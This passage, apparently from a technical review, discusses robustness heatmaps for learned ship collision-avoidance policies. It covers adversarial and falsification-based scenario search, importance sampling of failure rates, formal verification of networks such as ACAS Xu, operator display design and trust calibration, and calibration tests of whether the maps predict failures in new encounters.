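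Some of the 68 collisions may also have been unavoidable, because the target ships have no collision-avoidance program and the adversary steers them towards the own ship. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by making the other vessel obey the rules, so that a violation is the fault of the policy under test. The other vessel holds its course and speed when it has the right of way, and turns to starboard in a head-on encounter.

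Müller and colleagues use the failures for training. A program adjusts the other vessel's movements to minimise the policy's robustness value, trying up to 320 versions of each situation. It adds the resulting scenario to a pool of 1,024, and the policy trains on scenarios from that pool. To combine distances and angles in one value, they convert both into time. In their model, the vessels travel at up to 15 metres per second and turn at up to 0.86 degrees per second, so a margin of 60 metres becomes 4 seconds and a turn that falls 8 degrees short becomes about −9 seconds.

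They trained one group of policies on random scenarios and three other groups on scenarios from search algorithms, using a different algorithm for each group. Each group had ten training runs. They then tested all the policies on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 from the searches. The ranges below cover the three search algorithms.

| Result | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on search results |
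|---|---|---|
| Random tests: duty to give way arose | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random tests: followed the rule when it applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random tests: reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Search-based tests: followed the rule when it applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

The policies trained on search results followed the rules more often even in the random tests, which resembled the other group's training. This is stronger evidence of a real improvement than the larger gap in the last row, because those tests came from the pools the search-trained policies had trained on. But the search-trained policies reached their goal far less often, so a map coloured by arrivals would have become redder while a map coloured by rule compliance became greener.

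A rule of the form "if there is a crossing ship, give way" holds automatically when no ship is crossing. If Müller and colleagues had counted every random test, including those where the rule didn't apply, the ordinary policies would have scored 95.7 percent for compliance, much better than they did. A cell's compliance score should therefore include only encounters in which the rule applied.

### From a search to a failure rate

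The same ordinary policies broke the rule in about 22 percent of the relevant random encounters and 64 percent of the relevant search-based ones. Neither figure is their failure rate at sea. A search deliberately runs many tests where failure is likely, so the share of failures depends on how well it searches as well as how often the system fails.

Importance sampling corrects for this. Let $p(c)$ be the probability of conditions $c$ in operation, $q(c)$ the probability that the search picks them, and $f(c)$ equal 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

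$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_c p(c)\,f(c) = \sum_c q(c)\,\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}\,f(c),$$

so each test should count in proportion to $p(c)/q(c)$.

In an invented example, a gale with three ships nearby makes up 0.5 percent of a ship's encounters, but a search does 600 of its 1,000 runs in those conditions. The policy fails in 540 of those runs and in 4 of the other 400. Counting all runs equally gives a failure rate of 54.4 percent. Weighting the two groups by how often they occur gives $0.005 \times 0.90 + 0.995 \times 0.01 = 1.4$ percent.

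The difference is even larger for the runway network, where the search by Moss and colleagues found 571 failures in 999 images, or 57 percent. When they weighted the surrogate's map by how often an aircraft would be at each glide slope and distance, the estimated failure probability was 0.58 percent. Drawing the same number of images from normal approaches would have turned up about six failures, enough for a rough estimate of the rate but far too few to outline several failure regions, so the search was still worthwhile. Moss and colleagues warn that the 0.58 percent figure depends largely on the assumed approaches, which had glide slopes averaging 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. Flight records would give a more realistic distribution.

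Running extra tests in one cell of a heatmap doesn't in itself bias that cell's failure rate, because the rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. But the search can bias the rate if it also chooses conditions that the map doesn't show. For example, if it fills a cell for crossing ships mainly with fast ferries, the cell will be redder than it should be. Testers can avoid this by letting the search choose only the cell and drawing the hidden conditions from ordinary traffic. Otherwise, they have to reweight the tests within each cell.

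Reweighting requires both $p$ and $q$. The adversary that moves waypoints is penalised for sharp turns, but testers would still need to know how often real ships follow such routes to turn its 68 collisions into a rate. An optimiser that tries 320 versions of one situation and keeps the most damaging has no simple $q$. Failures from these methods can mark weak spots on a map, but to measure the failure rate, testers have to run new, randomly chosen encounters in the same cells.

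### Boundaries and worst-case grids

On many maps, the most useful information is where the colour changes. If a policy nearly always succeeds in one region and nearly always fails in another, further tests deep inside either region add little. On a map of 20 by 20 cells, a fairly straight boundary crosses at most about 40 cells. Running 300 tests in each of these and 10 in each of the others takes 15,600 runs, compared with 120,000 for 300 tests in every cell. Ten runs alone give only a rough estimate of a cell's success rate, so the saving depends on neighbouring cells being alike, as the surrogate assumes.

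Moss and colleagues find the boundary from the predicted failure probability $\hat f(c)$. The product $\hat f(c)(1 - \hat f(c))$ is highest, at 0.25, where the surrogate considers success and failure equally likely. Their boundary rule picks the largest value of

$$\left[\hat f(c)\left(1 - \hat f(c)\right) + \lambda\,\sigma(c)\right] p(c)^{1/(\alpha t)},$$

where $t$ is the number of the round and $\alpha$ is a constant. In later rounds the exponent shrinks, so the rule moves on from boundaries in common conditions to those in rare ones.

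A boundary rule can keep refining the edge of the first failure region it finds and miss another. When Moss and colleagues used it alone with 90 tests on the problem with two squares, the estimated failure probability was off by 94 percent on average over five repetitions. Choosing tests only by uncertainty gave an error of 4.4 percent, and using all three rules together gave 3.6 percent. Five repetitions are too few to separate the last two results, but they clearly show the risk of testing only near boundaries.

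In *Adaptive Generation of Challenging Scenarios for Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2018) look for boundaries between kinds of outcome, such as reaching the goal and colliding, where a small change in the scenario greatly changes what the vehicle does. For a ship, this search could find the traffic density at which a policy switches from passing behind a crossing ship to cutting across its bow, even if both manoeuvres avoid a collision.

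Other programs search for the worst case in each cell. They adapt an algorithm from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites* (2015). The mapmaker chooses two features of a scenario and divides their ranges into a grid. The program takes a scenario already on the grid, changes it slightly, runs it, and works out which cell the new version belongs in. If that cell is empty, the program puts the new scenario there. If it holds a milder case, the new scenario replaces it. Failures from one part of the map thus become starting points for finding failures elsewhere. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *DeepHyperion* to test a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator.

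The result already looks like a robustness heatmap, but it has the drawbacks of any worst-case map, and its axes may not suit an operator. Some of the features used in *DeepHyperion* describe how the vehicle behaved during the test, such as how much its steering varied. These features help developers understand a failure, but an operator can't use them to look up a cell because their values are known only after the encounter.

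### Proof instead of sampling

Simulations cannot cover every condition in a cell, no matter how many are run. Formal verification is meant to cover them all by calculating what a network can output for a whole range of inputs at once. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) use such calculations in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to protect a learned policy from errors in its observations.

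Suppose a neuron computes $z = x_1 - 2x_2$ and outputs $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. If sensor error means that $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, then $z$ lies between −0.3 and 0.3. The neuron's output could be positive or zero, so an exact calculation has to consider both cases. With $k$ such neurons, there can be up to $2^k$ combinations of cases. Finding exact bounds is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large networks.

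A faster calculation encloses the neuron's bent response between two straight lines, here $0.5z$ below and $0.5z + 0.15$ above. Repeating this through every layer gives guaranteed limits on the network's output, but they are wider than necessary. The calculation may therefore fail to prove that a safe command is safe, but it never proves a false statement.

The method by Everett and colleagues works with a network that predicts the future reward of each possible action. It finds a lower limit for each prediction over all true positions consistent with the sensor reading, then picks the action whose lower limit is highest. In simulated encounters with pedestrians, this made the policy more robust to noise and deliberate disturbances. The guarantee covers only the network's predictions, so if the network is wrong about how pedestrians will move, the action with the highest lower limit can still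 end in a collision.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known proofs for a learned collision-avoidance system concern ACAS Xu, which advises uncrewed aircraft on turns to avoid an intruder. An early prototype stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

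*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an exact method for verifying such networks and used it to check ten properties. The method proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. At the same height, the two would meet in under a second, so the proof rules out a gross error at close range but doesn't show that the network turned the aircraft in time. Another property required a network that had advised a weak left turn to either repeat that advice or change it to "clear of conflict". The method found inputs for which a network gave different advice.

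Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of advice. Reachability analysis follows that sequence for sets of conditions instead of single runs. A program works out what advice the network could give across all the positions, headings and speeds in a cell. It then calculates every state the two aircraft could reach by the next decision, and repeats the process from those states. If none of the states reached is a collision, the whole starting cell is safe within the model.

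In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used this approach to prove that networks inspired by this family of systems avoid collisions when the aircraft's movements stay within set limits. When they loosened the limits, they found encounters that might be unsafe. The approach can include sensor error and pilot delay, but these enlarge the set of possible states and make a proof harder.

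Bak and Tran (2022) examined the early ACAS Xu networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They worked backwards from collisions to find starting states that could lead to them. To make this manageable, they rounded the network's inputs to a grid and used a finer grid whenever the safety proof failed. They found starting positions, headings and speeds from which the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide.

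The analysis assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, ideal turns and an intruder that flies straight. A proof of safety under these assumptions would have revealed little about flights with noisy sensors or a turning intruder. The collisions are stronger evidence, because the system failed even in these easy conditions. However, they don't show how often a flight would start from one of the states that led to a collision, and they concern an early prototype rather than later versions.

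A heatmap based on these methods could use green for cells with a safety proof, red for cells with a confirmed collision, and grey for undecided cells. A green cell would then be stronger evidence of safety than any number of successful simulations, as long as the proof's assumptions are printed beside the map.

### Lidar and camera policies

Proofs are much harder for policies that work from raw sensor readings. Splitting the five ACAS Xu inputs into 20 intervals each gives 3.2 million boxes to check. The container-ship policies used 41 lidar beams, and splitting each reading into only two intervals gives about 2.2 trillion boxes. Most of these combinations can't occur, because one obstacle determines many readings at once. A verifier can divide up the obstacle's possible positions instead, but it then needs a model of what the lidar measures for each of them.

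In such a model, a reading can jump from 300 metres to the lidar's maximum of 1,341 when the obstacle's edge moves slightly out of a beam. A small box of positions that spans this jump includes both values, so the calculated range of steering commands may be too wide to prove anything. The possible positions also spread with each decision, which makes long encounters harder to analyse than short ones.

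A proof also needs a limit on the sensor error, but the normally distributed noise in the container-ship experiment has no limit. If the limit is set at three standard deviations, each reading is within it 99.7 percent of the time. With 41 independent readings per scan, about one scan in ten has at least one error outside the limit, and the guarantee doesn't apply to those scans.

Cameras make the problem larger still. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 inputs, and there is no simple formula for the set of all images that show a fishing boat in rain. Newer verification programs can handle much bigger networks than those of ACAS Xu, but they typically prove only that small changes to a given image won't alter the result. Moving the boat 50 metres changes the image far more than that. Moss and colleagues vary only the glide slope and distance, and use a simulator to draw the runway,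 so they don't have to vary the pixels directly. This makes sampling practical, but a verifier would have to analyse the simulator's drawing process along with the network to prove anything about the same two conditions.

Lack of access can also be an obstacle, because a proof about a network requires its weights. The co-simulation by Sitorus and colleagues lets suppliers connect compiled models without revealing how they work. A testing body that receives a collision-avoidance system in that form can simulate it and search for failures, but can't verify the network inside.

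## Showing the map to the person in charge

A robustness heatmap can help people plan a voyage, set the limits within which the policy may steer, and decide when to take over from it. A planner has hours or days to study the map, and whoever sets the limits may have months. An operator supervising a live encounter may have only a few minutes, so the map is much harder to use for deciding when to take over.

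### Planning and limits

A planner can combine the map with forecasts of traffic and weather. If the ship is likely to have $n_B$ encounters in the conditions of cell $B$, and the policy fails in a share $p_B$ of such encounters, the expected number of failures on the voyage is

$$\sum_B n_B\,p_B.$$

Suppose a voyage has 20 encounters in light traffic, where the policy fails 0.1 percent of the time, and 10 in a crowded strait, where it fails 2 percent of the time. The expected number of failures is $0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22$. The strait accounts for about nine-tenths of that, so the planner could have a person steer there and leave the policy in control for the rest of the voyage. The planner could also assign the operator fewer ships while this one is in the strait.

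The people who set the operational envelope can start from the cells where the upper bound on the failure rate is acceptable, and must then allow for measurement error and handover time. Suppose the policy is reliable in winds up to 25 knots, the wind sensor can be off by 2 knots, and the wind can rise by 4 knots while an operator takes control. The limit should then be 19 knots. Before settling on a number, engineers can rerun doubtful cells and examine conditions that the map doesn't show. The operator only needs to know whether the ship is inside the limit, and doesn't have to interpret colours under time pressure.

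### Finding the right cell during an encounter

Live supervision adds a chain of steps between the map and the decision:

1. Software estimates the current conditions from the ship's sensors and other data.
2. It finds the matching cell.
3. The display shows the score there and how much evidence supports it.
4. The display marks conditions outside the tested range.
5. A prompt reaches the operator while there is still time to act.

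If the software misjudges the current conditions, it can select the wrong cell. With the safety layer that Pham and colleagues tested, 1.1 percent of passages ended in collision when positions were accurate and 18.2 percent when they had 10 metres of noise. If the software treats noisy positions as accurate, the operator sees about a seventeenth of the true collision rate. The policy and the display also depend on the same sensors, so a single fault can make the policy fail and the display show green.

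Software can estimate noise from the differences between each new position and the position a tracking program predicted. With $n$ independent differences, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, so getting within 10 percent takes about 50 differences. At one position every 10 seconds, that is more than eight minutes. After a ship enters fog, the map could therefore show an outdated colour for most of an encounter.

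Some faults hardly affect these gaps. For example, a false satellite-navigation signal can shift the reported position smoothly, so each reading agrees with the last. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), surveyed mariners said an AI assistant might give wrong advice because of such false signals, jamming or faulty sensors. A heatmap would be vulnerable to the same problems.

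When the software cannot determine which cell applies, it can multiply each cell's failure rate by the probability that the ship is in that cell and add the results. If there is a 70 percent chance that the positions are accurate and a 30 percent chance that they have 10 metres of noise, the collision rate to show is $0.7 \times 1.1 + 0.3 \times 18.2 = 6.2$ percent. This is much more cautious than showing 1.1 percent, the rate for the likelier cell, but it works only if the two probabilities are about right.

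Even with perfect measurements, the cell's score may not describe the current situation. The score comes from encounters that began in certain conditions, usually many minutes before the closest approach, and the policy may have done something unusual by the time the operator looks. Suppose the policy failed in 20 of 1,000 simulated encounters. In 970 of the encounters, it had started to turn by six minutes before the closest approach, and only 2 of those failed. In the other 30, it had not started to turn, and 18 failed. A display that keeps showing the starting score gives a failure rate of 2 percent, but the relevant rate is 60 percent for an operator who can see at six minutes that the ship has not turned. Testers can calculate this rate if they record what the policy had done at several points in each simulation.

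When several ships are nearby, software could look up a separate cell for each one and find them all green, but the policy may have handled each kind of encounter only when it occurred alone. The operator needs the score for the combination of encounters, and the display should mark any combination that hasn't been tested.

### Colours, numbers and blank cells

A failure count is easier to interpret than an unexplained shade of yellow. "6 failures in 300 similar tests" shows the operator both the rate and the amount of evidence, and a second line could give the 95 percent interval, 0.9 to 4.3 percent. A margin in metres is closer to how navigators judge a passing distance, but an average margin can hide collisions. The distance the ship exceeded in 95 percent of similar tests would be more useful than the average. But the failure rate is the better main figure for deciding whether to take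 over, because the operator can compare it with their own.

Red and green are risky choices for the colour scale. Navigation displays may already use colours for danger, as five-level CPA and TCPA overlays do, so red could mean either that another ship is close or that the policy is unreliable. Some people also have trouble telling red from green. A single colour that darkens as the failure rate rises would avoid both problems if nothing else on the screen uses it. Hatching could mark cells with little evidence.

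A blank cell on a grid clearly has no score, but an unmarked area on a navigation chart looks like ordinary water, so an operator could easily assume there is no problem. Untested conditions on the chart need a visible pattern and the words "not tested".

Software can recognise untested situations by checking whether the cell, or a small area around the current conditions, contains any tests. Comparing each condition with its highest tested value is not enough, because testers may have tried strong wind and heavy traffic only separately. The check will still miss a condition that nobody thought to record. If the simulations never included a tug pulling a barge on a long line, the lookup may treat the two as separate vessels and return a green cell. Programs that detect unfamiliar sensor inputs may help, but they are separate from the map.

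On a chart, the colour probably belongs on the ship's planned track. Colouring the whole sea would cover depths and other vessels with scores for places where the ship isn't going. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) presents display concepts in which the collision-avoidance system draws its next three manoeuvring steps, each six minutes long. Colouring each step would give the operator up to 18 minutes' warning of places where the policy is less reliable. The later steps would be less certain because they depend on forecasts of what the other ships will do.

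Van de Merwe and colleagues warn that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor, so their minimum display gives only the system's decision and planned actions. A second layer adds the analysis behind the decision, including which ships the system treats as relevant, and a third adds the input data and the condition of the sensors. A heatmap could follow the same order, with a short statement of reliability next to the planned manoeuvre and the full grid available on request. But sensor condition would need to move up from the third layer when it determines which cell of the heatmap applies. Otherwise the supervisor could not tell that the reliability figure depends on a doubtful noise estimate.

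### Prompting the operator in time

If the own ship detects a target 4 nautical miles ahead and the two are closing at 20 knots, the closest approach is 12 minutes away. Suppose an operator needs one minute to notice a prompt and switch to the right ship, two to understand the traffic and one to choose a manoeuvre, and the ship needs four more to turn and open up enough distance. The prompt must arrive at least eight minutes before the closest approach, when the ships are still 2.7 nautical miles apart, which is at most four minutes after the first detection. If fog arrived at the same time as the target, an accurate noise estimate that takes eight minutes would come too late.

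Without prompts, the operator would often miss the display. One operator supervising six ships would give each ship about 10 minutes of attention an hour. If those minutes form one block and the display is useful for four minutes of an encounter, the operator has a $(10 + 4)/60$, or 23 percent, chance of looking at the right ship at some point in those four minutes.

An operator may also start dismissing prompts without looking after learning that most are unnecessary. Suppose each of the six ships has two encounters an hour, a quarter of these fall in cells that trigger a prompt, and the policy fails in 10 percent of that quarter. The operator gets 24 prompts in an eight-hour shift, of which two or three precede a failure. Even though the cells are accurate, about nine out of ten prompts concern an encounter that the policy would have handled. It would be better to reserve an audible alarm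 for cases where both the failure rate and the risk of collision are high, and to use a silent mark for the rest.

The order of ships on the operator's screen also matters. A ship in a moderate cell with nine minutes until its closest approach should appear above one in a bad cell with no traffic expected for an hour. If each of six ships independently needed attention 5 percent of the time, two or more would need it at once about 3 percent of the time. But ships in the same fog bank are not independent, and several of their cells could turn red together. No display can solve that problem for a single operator, so planners should use the map to decide how many ships one person may supervise in a given area and weather forecast.

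Zhang and colleagues propose a framework in which software also estimates the operator's workload and trust from evidence such as response times and past interventions, and adjusts the detail and timing of explanations to match. A busy operator might see only the most urgent ship. This could reduce clutter, but the added estimates can be wrong, and an error could hide a warning the operator needs.

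### Whether the operator would do better

A red cell means that the policy performs badly, but the operator may perform just as badly in the same conditions. Let $p_\pi$ be the policy's failure rate and $p_h$ the operator's, counting the risks of the handover. If a failure costs $C$ and taking over costs $k$ in time and attention, the operator should take over when

$$(p_\pi - p_h)\,C > k.$$

If the policy fails in 10 percent of encounters in thick fog and a remote operator would fail in 12 percent, taking over makes failure more likely. Slowing the ship early may be better than either.

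A robustness heatmap shows only $p_\pi$. A simulator experiment described by Zhang and colleagues suggests that $p_h$ also depends heavily on the conditions. An operator handled an encounter first with radar data alone, then with an added camera that had a narrow field of view. With the camera, the operator slowed down before turning sharply, which was more cautious and safer, and said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment. A second map, built from operators' performance in the same simulated encounters, would show where a takeover is likely to help. Building it would take many hours of operators' time, since people can't run thousands of encounters an hour.

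### Experiments with navigators

Nobody appears to have tested whether a robustness heatmap helps navigators take over at better moments. Researchers have mainly tested displays of the system's planned manoeuvre and its reasons. Xu et al. study how people supervise several autonomous agents, using a scheme with levels of transparency. The second level covers the reasoning behind a decision. The third covers the decision's predicted consequences, including the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty of the prediction. A heatmap belongs at the third level, so experiments that show only the reasoning are indirect evidence of whether it would help.

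In the largest controlled experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, half of them simple and half complex, with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, without increasing mental workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning in both simple and complex traffic. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution in applying transparency where time is short.

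*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, reports that the displays were based on observations of and interviews with a total of 11 navigators. The team left weather and technical failures out of its traffic situations, although a reliability display would matter most in those conditions. The navigators' task was also to understand the system, which is only part of deciding whether to replace it.

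*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator experiment that measured the situation awareness and satisfaction of nautical students and licensed navigators as they used several layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next, which is encouraging for a display of likely failures. However, the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. A passive operator is less likely to question a green cell, so high satisfaction would not be enough to justify the display.

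*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. The system scores each option on objectives such as collision risk, the COLREGs and keeping to the planned speed, then names the objective on which the proposal most improves on the alternative. Four experienced mariners watched videos, which they could pause and rewind, of four encounters and accepted or declined each proposal.

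All four accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single target ship. In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three declined because they wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the COLREGs. A map of the policy's reliability would not have been enough to decide between the proposal and such a manoeuvre, because it would not have scored what the ships might arrange by radio.

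The mariners rated the explanations as useful, but their ratings suggested that the extra information might slow their reactions. One largely ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the drawn track was enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times in traffic with several ships. Jose and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, which would also suit a detailed heatmap. The study had no comparison group without explanations and did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so it is useful for designing a display but can't show that operators make better choices with one.

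### Trust that matches reliability

Operators rely on automation appropriately when their trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Zhang and colleagues find that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust, and that much of the published guidance on trust and transparency has no experimental support.

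*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) is the study of trust with the most detail on a single encounter. The researchers told 26 seafarers in a simulator that they were observing an autonomous bulk carrier as a container ship approached from starboard. An experienced operator was actually steering the carrier according to a script. Depending on the run, the carrier turned to starboard early, at the normal time or at the last moment, or turned to port against the rules, but it always avoided the container ship. The participants could not intervene. After each run, they rated their trust at five stages of the encounter.

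Trust fell when the ship began to decide on and carry out its manoeuvre, then partly recovered. The average ratings for the five stages differed by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale (3.62 to 3.94), though Song and colleagues call the fall sharp. When they rated the earlier stages, the seafarers also knew how the encounter had ended. A clearer result is that they trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard than when it turned to port, with both turns made at the normal time.

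The seafarers judged the system by its manoeuvre, which is sensible but incomplete, because a policy can begin a correct turn to starboard and still fail because of a strong current. A map could warn of that before it shows in the manoeuvre. Trust also differed widely between seafarers. In the statistical model, conditions, stages and background explained 34 percent of the variation in trust, and adding differences between individuals raised this to 77 percent. Two operators may well react differently to the same yellow cell, so a company that uses such a display should train them on what to do for each colour.

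Jirak and colleagues also measured trust in an online survey with 66 complete responses. About half the respondents were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents saw still images of a clear encounter and a more ambiguous one in dense traffic, along with an assistant's recommendation and how important speed and rudder were to it. Trust was about the same for both encounters. Most respondents disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

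The assistant was correct in both encounters, so stable trust was a reasonable response. The survey does not show whether trust would have fallen if the assistant had become unreliable in the denser traffic, which is the change a heatmap is meant to reveal. In written answers, respondents worried that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that junior officers would not learn to judge traffic. These are opinions about a future system, but they are consistent with the passivity that Madsen and colleagues observed in their simulator.

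### Pilots and drivers

Experiments in aviation and driving come closer to the idea because they showed people how an automated system's reliability was changing. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw its confidence as it changed.

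Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The comparison closely resembles the choice between showing an operator a policy's average success rate and showing the score for the current cell. It is the best evidence that showing the current cell's score can improve decisions as well as ratings. One important difference is that the pilots saw the aid's confidence in its current judgement, while a heatmap shows how often a policy failed in past simulations of similar conditions.

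Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested a display for drivers in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. Fifty-nine drivers sat in a simulated car that drove itself through snow, and one group continuously saw how uncertain it was that the car could keep driving itself. That group took control faster when necessary and trusted the car less. They also spent more time looking away from the road.

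An operator who relies on the display can look away from a ship in a green cell and attend to another. This can save time if the display is accurate, but it is dangerous if the noise estimate is wrong and the cell should be red, because the operator will take over later.

In a later driving experiment, *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers saw an animated heartbeat and a number that represented the car's uncertainty while they worked on a visual search task. The display helped them adjust their trust and take over more safely, but it significantly increased their workload and made the search task harder. The 34 navigators had no extra workload, but they interpreted one system at a time. Their result is weak evidence about an operator with six ships, who, like the drivers, has other visual tasks.

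Research on plant operators gives another reason not to assume that the benefit will carry over to ships. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments. Transparency helped operators in the first two, where the automation worked on individual components, but the benefit did not reappear in the third, where the automation controlled whole procedures. A policy that steers a ship through an entire encounter is more like the automation in the third experiment.

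The experiments with pilots and drivers are a good reason to test a live reliability display, but not yet to rely on one at sea. A suitable experiment would put navigators in charge of simulated encounters, some of which the policy would fail, and record both the failures they prevented and their unnecessary takeovers. Counting only prevented failures would favour an operator who always takes over. To detect an increase in the share of failures prevented from 60 to 80 percent, with the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, researchers would need about 82 failing encounters for each display. With four such encounters per navigator, each group would need at least 21 navigators, and more if one person's decisions tend to be alike. One group should use a map with some cells deliberately wrong, so that researchers can measure how often a cell wrongly marked green stops an operator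 from stepping in.

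## Do the maps predict failures in unseen encounters?

A robustness heatmap summarises past encounters, usually simulated, but an operator has to decide about the next one. Suppose testers have mapped a policy's failure rate against wind speed and the number of nearby ships, in winds of up to 25 knots and with up to five ships. A new encounter can differ from their tests in four ways, listed in order of difficulty.

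| Step | Example | What must hold for the map to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New random draw within a tested cell | Same wind and number of ships, but different positions and speeds | The cell had enough runs, and the hidden conditions are as common as in the tests |
| New combination of tested conditions | Five ships in 25 knots of wind, when the tests covered each only separately | The two conditions act together in the way the map assumes |
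| Conditions beyond the tested range | 35 knots of wind | The trend up to 25 knots continues |
| Another simulator or the real vessel | A real ship in 15 knots of wind with two others nearby | The simulator is accurate enough for the policy to fail in the same conditions |

With a new random draw, the map can be wrong only because of chance or because the mix of hidden conditions has changed, for example on a route with more fast ferries. Nobody has measured the failure rates for new combinations of conditions or wider ranges. On a real vessel, even the measured rates can change, because the hull, sensors and other crews don't behave exactly like simulated ones.

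### How to test a map

A fair test treats the map's colours as forecasts and checks them against new encounters:

1. The developers freeze the policy and the map, including the map's axes, cell edges and colour limits.
2. Testers choose held-out encounters that had no part in training the policy or building the map. If these come from recorded traffic, the testers hold out whole days or sea areas, because two encounters from the same hour can be nearly identical.
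3. For each encounter, software looks up a failure probability using only what an operator would know in time to act.
4. The policy steers to the end of the encounter without help, and the testers score the result from the ships' true positions.
5. The testers compare the probabilities with the outcomes.

The policy has to finish each encounter, because if an operator takes control in every red cell, nobody learns whether the policy would have failed there.

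Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Of all the encounters with a predicted failure probability of about 5 percent, about 5 percent should end in failure. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared error of the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of failure, and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. One measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen failure had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A map can rank encounters well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged.

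The map should also predict failures better than two simple forecasts made from the same data. One assigns every encounter the overall failure rate, and the other uses only the distance at CPA. Policies probably fail more often when ships are due to pass close together, so a map could do reasonably well just by identifying dangerous traffic. The operator's radar display already shows that traffic, so a map that can't beat the CPA forecast adds nothing to it.

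### When failures are rare

In a hypothetical test, a policy fails in 20 of 10,000 held-out encounters. The map had flagged 500 encounters as risky.

| | Policy failed | Policy succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 484 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,496 | 9,500 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The map flags 80 percent of the failures, but only 3.2 percent of its warnings precede a failure. That is sixteen times the overall failure rate of 0.2 percent, yet an operator who took over at every warning would do so needlessly in 484 of the 500 flagged encounters.

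The measures of forecast quality also give conflicting impressions. Forecasting a 0.2 percent chance of failure for every encounter gives a Brier score of 0.001996. A perfectly calibrated map that predicts 3.2 percent for flagged encounters and 0.04 percent for the rest scores 0.001949, an improvement of only 2.4 percent. Yet the same map's ranking score is 0.88, which sounds excellent. Testers should therefore publish the table of counts along with any summary score.

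Twenty failures in 10,000 encounters are also too few to estimate precisely the share of failures that the map finds. The 95 percent interval runs from 58 to 92 percent. A simulator can run many more encounters, but a real ship can't, so sea trials could instead compare predicted passing distances with observed ones, which every encounter provides. However, a map that predicts ordinary passing distances well may still miss the rare failures.

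### Measuring a policy without predicting its failures

Many studies measure a policy's success rate in new surroundings, which is different from predicting it. In *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)*, Lesy, Herremans and colleagues (2026) present a simulator for ports and inland waterways. They trained a policy to steer a small ferry through randomly generated port channels with buoys and moving vessels. The share of training episodes in which it reached the goal without a collision eventually rose to about 60 percent. They then ran 10 episodes in each of 25 new ports, and the policy succeeded in 57.2 percent of the 250 episodes.

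This is good evidence that the policy had not merely memorised its training ports. The training figure was about right as an average, but it is nearly useless for predicting which new episodes will fail. Predicting a 40 percent chance of failure in every new episode gives a Brier score of 0.246, barely better than the 0.25 from predicting 50 percent every time.

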